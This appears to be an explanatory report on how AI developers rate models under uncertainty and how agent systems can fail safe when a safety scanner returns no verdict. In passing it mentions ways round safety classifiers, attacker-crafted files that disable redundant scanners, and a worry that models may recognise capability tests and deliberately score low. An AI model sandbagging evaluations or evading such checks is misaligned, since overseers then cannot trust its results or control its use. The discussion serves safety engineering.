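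In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic also observed that the closer a model is to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A developer should therefore expect to lack a verdict on the models closest to a threshold, where the verdict matters most.

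The rating had practical effects:

- Classifiers began checking what users sent to Opus 4 and what it replied, and blocking a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- Anthropic added slower monitoring after the fact and paid outsiders to report ways round the classifiers.
- It strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave its systems, because the weights are so large that a thief would need time to copy them.

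Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might return to the weaker protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It also established that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4, so the precaution raised the protections by only one level.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra began as a precaution and later became a finding. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, the company announced that it could not "rule out Critical capability level at this time" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government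 agencies and safety organisations.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, which made even a perfect score hard to interpret. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities.

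Companies have continued to assign ratings under uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google, in its safety assessment of that model, announced in September 2026, also could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. For GPT-6.2, released in November, OpenAI worded its ratings as findings, which it had not done for GPT-5. It "determined" that both versions met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology.

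A developer can also withhold the whole model while it looks for evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It now also requires "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. This slows releases, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it avoids relying on safeguards that may not work.

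### Arguments for and against the precautionary default

The case for precaution rests on the same comparison of losses as the decision to withhold an unread document. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is above a danger threshold. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm, and safeguards that prevent this harm would block legitimate work worth 1 unit. The expected loss is 10 units without safeguards and 1 unit with them. With these figures, the safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. The company can also reverse the decision later, as it can when it withholds a document.

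Precaution also gives a company time to practise using its safeguards. Anthropic wanted to test and improve its ASL-3 protections before a model definitely needed them. A company that waits for proof may have to build its safeguards while people are using a dangerous model.

However, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company tightened its default limits again for GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. Yet the new Astra is more capable. In a test of recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent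 for GPT-6 Astra.

These restrictions followed a finding that the models are dangerous, so they show the drawbacks safeguards can have but aren't examples of mistaken precautions. Restricting a model wrongly rated as dangerous would have similar drawbacks without the benefit. Companies can reduce these drawbacks by exempting users they have vetted, as Anthropic does for some filters, and by narrowing the filters over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, while the company works to reduce false alarms.

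Another objection is that precautionary ratings become routine. After GPT-5, OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as High in biology. In July 2026, it gave all three GPT-5.6 models this rating, including the fastest and cheapest one. If every model has the same rating, no one can use it to tell a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

A successor is usually at least as capable as the model before it, so keeping the old rating is a sensible starting point. This becomes a problem if nobody ever confirms the first rating, because each later rating then depends on an unconfirmed one. But companies have not applied the highest rating to everything. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 lacked the ability to help make novel chemical or biological weapons, because it still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Those weaknesses are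 evidence that the model lacks the ability, which a mere absence of proof of danger would not be.

The wording of a precautionary rating can also make it unclear which of a company's promises apply. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has "reached ASL-3" differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards may be the same, but a promise that applies once a model reaches a level might not apply to a precautionary rating. Companies could settle this by stating that a precautionary rating carries all the duties of a confirmed one.

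Precaution may also weaken a developer's incentive to test the model. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of danger, a perfect test would let the developer use safeguards only when the model needed them, for an average loss of 0.1. That is 9.9 less than the average loss from releasing the model without safeguards, but only 0.9 less than the loss from always using them. A developer that already uses safeguards might therefore reasonably decide that an expensive test is no longer worth it.

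This calculation assumes that the developer bears the harm from an attack. In reality, much of that harm falls on the public, while the developer loses the customers whose work its safeguards block. The developer then has more to gain from evaluating the model if safeguards are in place, because a reassuring result would let it remove them.

The record so far doesn't show that companies stop measuring. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra within a month, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still includes separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. But more tests may not settle the matter. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2's results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and he worries that the models may recognise such tests and deliberately do badly. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't. A slightly lower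 score is not a good reason to remove safeguards from a model that may be hiding its ability.

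## How can a system be built to limit the harm of a missing check?

Developers cannot guarantee that every check will return a result, but they can decide in advance what the system will do when one doesn't. Suppose a salesperson at a manufacturer asks an AI agent to email a price list to a customer. Before any file leaves the company, a scanner checks it for trade secrets and personal data. The scanner normally replies within 2 seconds, but this time it hasn't replied after 10.

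A careful design would respond in this order:

1. Record the result as "not computed", with the cause.
2. Retry the scan for up to a minute.
3. Try a second scanner that doesn't depend on the first.
4. If both fail, hold the file and allow the agent only actions that someone can undo.
5. Alert a person.
6. Send the file only after a scan of that exact file has returned "clean".

Most of the relevant experiments concern ordinary tools that failed, not safety checks, so much of this design rests on engineering judgement.

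### Recording the cause

The scan needs three possible results: "clean", "confidential" and "not computed". If the software has only the first two, it has to record a timeout as one of them. A "not computed" result should also include the cause, because a scan that timed out is worth retrying, but a locked file needs a password.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions against formal rules. If the guardrail cannot determine what an action would do, as with a market order without a price, it blocks the action and counts it in a separate category, "tool effect not completely modeled". In tests with harmless tasks, 2,310 of the 15,291 blocked actions (15 per cent) fell into this category. These blocks indicate gaps in the guardrail's description of its tools, not violations by the agent.

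The recorded cause can also be a symptom of an earlier failure. In one group of *LEANGUARD*'s medical tests, the agent was not allowed to register a patient, and most of its later actions failed because the patient was not registered. A log should therefore link each failure to the earliest failure that led to it.

### Retrying within a time limit

Retrying helps only if the fault goes away by itself. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect AI agents to tools. Of the failures they could classify, 91 per cent were permanent, meaning they lasted until someone fixed them. Another 8 per cent came and went, and less than 1 per cent were brief.

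These figures probably understate the value of retrying, because people seldom report a fault that has already disappeared. By contrast, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests how agents recover from brief faults, and 90 per cent of the faults it simulates are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors. To find out whether its scanner's faults are mostly brief, the company can record how often a second attempt succeeds.

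Three attempts of 10 seconds each, with pauses of 5 and 10 seconds, take 45 seconds. Longer pauses give an overloaded scanner time to recover. A program outside the agent should enforce the limit, because an agent may not stop by itself. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger of two models failed to finish 20 runs with faulty tools, and 18 of those ended only at the 50-minute limit.

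The agent can safely repeat a scan, but repeating an email could send it twice. If the mail server times out, the message may already have gone out, so the agent should check the "sent" folder before trying again.

### What a second scanner is worth

If two scanners are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of the time. But a power cut or a faulty update could disable both at once.

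Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which Rausand explains in the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*. The model divides a component's failures into those with an independent cause and those with a shared cause that disables every component. The beta factor, *β*, is the fraction of failures with a shared cause.

Let *Q* be the probability that a given scanner is down. A shared cause has disabled both scanners with probability *βQ*. Each scanner is down for a reason of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*Q*, so both are down for separate reasons with probability ((1 − *β*)*Q*)². Ignoring the tiny overlap between these cases, the probability that both are down is

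*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)².

If a tenth of each scanner's failures have a shared cause, the chance that both scanners fail at once is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11 per cent. That is about 11 times the figure for independent scanners, but about a ninth of the figure for one scanner.

| Scanners | Shared failures (*β*) | No scanner available | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1% | 864 seconds |
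| Two | 0 | 0.01% | 9 seconds |
| Two | 10% | 0.11% | 93 seconds |
| Three | 10% | 0.10% | 86 seconds |
| Two | 1% | 0.02% | 17 seconds |

A third scanner hardly helps, because the shared failures disable it too. Reducing the fraction of failures that are shared from 10 to 1 per cent helps far more.

Estimating *β* is the hard part. According to Rausand, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 estimates it with a checklist of about 40 questions, which gives 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that process their signals. Two AI scanners in the same data centre could easily share a larger fraction of their failures.

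Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a robot's backup components may share communication links, calibration or power. Scanners from two companies might still rely on the same login service or the same code for opening PDFs.

If the two scanners share that code, a file that crashes one will probably crash the other. An attacker can make such a file, so a second scanner protects better against outages than against attacks. Singh and colleagues address the same weakness by requiring two different detector designs.

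The model also leaves out partial failures, such as a fault that disables two of three scanners, and gradual ones. In Rausand's example, damp air slowly damages all the gas detectors in a room, but they may fail at widely separated times. Whatever disabled the first scanner may likewise be damaging the second, so the company should repair the first promptly even while the second still works.

The second scanner must look for the same things as the first. One that detects only credit card numbers could return "clean" for a list of secret prices. A backup that runs only in emergencies may stop working without anyone noticing, so the company should send it a few ordinary files every day.

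### Reducing the agent's permissions in stages

If both scanners fail, the agent can still write the email, save it as a draft and tell the salesperson that the file is waiting. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, lists narrowing an action as one safe response when permission or evidence is lacking.

*ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for controlling agents, assigns one of four levels of freedom to each kind of action. The company could also move between such levels as its scanners fail:

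| Level | When it applies | Emailing files to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Both scanners work | Agent sends files that pass the scan |
| Inform | One scanner works | Same, but staff review the log later |
| Approve first | Neither works | Agent prepares a draft and waits for a person |
| Hard stop | Neither works, and the failures look deliberate | Agent cannot send files at all |

A system's builders should decide what it may do without a safety check before an outage, when there is time to think the limits through. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes this for data centres, where a simulation tests each action before the control system carries it out. If the simulation is unavailable, the system may take only actions from a preset "safe envelope". These actions must not increase power use, move computing jobs or change network routes.

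*Governed MCP* (2026) takes a stricter approach. A language model checks every action, and the system denies all actions while the model is unavailable. This is simpler and leaves no list of exceptions to exploit, but an agent could not even read a calendar during an outage.

Staged permissions fail if someone wrongly classifies an action as reversible. For example, the company might let the agent share a link instead of an attachment because it can cancel the link later, but cancelling it doesn't help once the customer has downloaded the file. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends dry runs and "compensating actions", which make up for an earlier step. A dry run can catch a wrong address before the agent sends the email. Asking the customer to delete the file is a compensating action, but it doesn't make the contents secret again.

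### Holding the file and alerting a person

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how to hold an action. The system saves the agent's current state, notifies someone with the authority to decide, and suspends the agent until that person responds. The company should also set a deadline for the response. If nobody responds by then, the system should cancel the email and tell the salesperson, because sending it would still release the file unchecked.

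Held actions can take longer to clear than the outage lasted. The checker in *Governed MCP* handles about 2.8 actions per second in one configuration. Suppose a company uses this checker, receives 2 actions per second, and holds them during an outage instead of denying them. After a 10-minute outage, 1,200 actions are waiting. New ones keep arriving once the checker recovers, so the backlog shrinks by only 0.8 actions per second and takes 25 minutes to clear.

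One outage should produce one alert that lists all the held files, because staff who receive 1,200 separate alerts will probably stop reading them. The alert in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) includes the agent's full history and all the guardrail's feedback. It is designed for actions that keep breaking a rule, but someone dealing with a failed scan needs similar information, starting with the cause of the failure and the files affected.

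*ElephantBroker* distinguishes between requiring approval and requiring evidence. When a scan is missing, the system lacks evidence, and a manager who clicks "approve" without opening the file doesn't provide any. The alert should therefore offer three choices: read the file and record a verdict, wait for the scanner, or cancel.

### Resuming after the scan

While the file is on hold, the salesperson may add a column showing what each machine costs to make. A verdict on the old version would not cover that column. In Cruzes' design, an action that passes its check receives a certificate. If conditions change before the system acts, the certificate expires, and the system withholds the action and checks it again.

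The company can do the same with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Almost any edit changes the hash, so the mail program can block a file whose hash doesn't match the one the scanner cleared. The program should also require a new scan if the recipient or the scanner's rules have changed. The hash does not cover outside material, such as an online spreadsheet that the file links to.

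### When to stop trusting old readings

The verdict on an unedited price list may stay valid for months, whereas a sensor reading can expire within seconds. Cruzes proposes three ways to handle data that is missing or too old:

| Kind of value | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Estimates it, with a wider margin of error | A data centre's water use |
| Critical to safety | Assumes a conservative bound | Spare electrical capacity |
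| Has no safe substitute | Halts decisions that depend on it | Whether a network link has raised an alarm |

A conservative bound based on the last reading weakens as that reading ages. If the reading showed 10 megawatts of spare capacity and demand can rise by at most 0.5 megawatts a minute, the system can count on 6 megawatts after 8 minutes, enough to start a job that needs 5. After 12 minutes it can count on only 4, so the job has to wait.

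Each value also carries a flag that shows whether it is a fresh measurement, an estimate or a bound. Cruzes sets each value's maximum age by how fast the value can change. For the carbon emissions of grid electricity, the maximum is 5 minutes, because a reading from 15 minutes ago could lead the system to place a job where emissions now exceed the operator's limit.

The policy rests on engineering judgement, as Cruzes presents it in a tutorial without an experiment comparing it with simpler rules. It also depends on someone classifying each value correctly, and a value's behaviour can change. Water use, for example, changes slowly until a pipe bursts. A bound that is safe for one decision may also be harmful for another. For example, assuming that little power is left prevents the system from starting too many jobs, but could make it shut down jobs unnecessarily.

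### Robots that wait for a verdict

Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AGM*, applied a similar rule to a robot arm that had to complete a series of steps, such as putting five cubes in a bin and then pressing a button. The control system moves to the next step when a check confirms that the arm has completed the current one. On the physical robot, these checks ran on a separate computer, so a network fault could interrupt them.

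If a check fails to run, the system receives a special marker, which it never treats as a verdict. It stays at the same step and retries the check after a pause. A time limit stops it from waiting forever.

Gao and colleagues did not test this rule, because they discarded every trial in which such a fault occurred. The robot's success rates of 100 per cent on one task and 82 per cent on another therefore cover only trials in which the checks ran.

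They tested what happens if the system skips the checks and counts every attempt as a success. In a simulated task in which the arm repeatedly placed a cube on a target, the success rate fell from 100 to 32 per cent. When the arm filled a bin, the rate fell only from 84 to 82 per cent, because a cube released over the bin nearly always landed in it. These results support not treating a missing verdict as a pass, at least where attempts often fail.

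The time limit must also lead to a safe outcome. If the check rejects a step two or three times in a row, depending on the step, the system moves on anyway. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can prevent the robot from stalling but result in a wrong count. Miscounting a cube does little harm, but a robot carrying a person would need to reach a minimal risk condition instead of moving on.

### Testing with deliberate failures

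Developers can test these measures by causing failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection. Iannillo and colleagues built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can return errors, alter or delay replies, or send nothing. They gave 25 tasks to agents based on two language models and three frameworks, the software that manages an agent's planning and use of tools.

When tools had faults, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished 88 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the model and framework. A company that counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. One agent skipped its unit-conversion tool and did every calculation from memory. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for using the right tools. Some agents also skipped tools that were working.

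The larger model had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but kept no larger a share of its normal score. The frameworks seemed to matter more, but they encountered different numbers of faults, so Iannillo and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. Although both models came from the same family and the faults affected ordinary tools, a company should not assume that a more capable model will make up for poor error handling.

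For the sales agent, the main question is whether an unchecked file left the company, not whether the agent finished its task. The company could run these tests with harmless files:

| Deliberate failure | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Delay the scanner's reply by two minutes | Record a timeout and try the second scanner |
| Cut the reply off halfway | Record a malformed reply, never "clean" |
| Attach a corrupt file | Record it as unreadable and ask for a new copy |
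| Switch off the login service that both scanners use | Hold all outgoing files and send one alert |
| Edit a file while it is on hold | Scan it again |

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests some types of fault separately as well as in a mixture, which makes it easier to see which type an agent handles badly. Longer tasks are more likely to run into a fault. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each step that uses a tool has its own chance of a fault. If that chance is 10 per cent, a task with five such steps has a 41 per cent chance of at least one fault.

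That study tests plausible but wrong replies separately, because they don't cause an ordinary error. To find such mistakes in the scanner's verdicts, the company needs test files whose correct verdicts it already knows.

### Reporting coverage beside accuracy

Suppose the company tests its scanner on 10,000 files, of which 200 are confidential. The scanner cannot read 50 of the confidential files because they have passwords, and it cannot read 50 of the other files either. It correctly identifies 144 of the 150 confidential files it can read.

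The scanner reads only 75 per cent of the confidential files and catches 96 per cent of those, so it catches 72 per cent of all the confidential files. Yet the company could truthfully report that the scanner has 99 per cent coverage overall and catches 96 per cent of the confidential files it reads. A useful report would therefore give coverage separately for harmful and harmless cases.

It should also state what happened to the unread files. With the same scanner accuracy and coverage, 6 confidential files get out if the system holds the unread files, and 56 get out if it sends them.

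### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the article, developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't specify when a system should block, retry or ask a person.

The same article requires developers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. It does not explicitly mention coverage, so a developer might report accuracy only for the cases the system could read.

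These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who may receive public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that emails price lists would probably not count as high-risk, so these safeguards would be voluntary for its developer.
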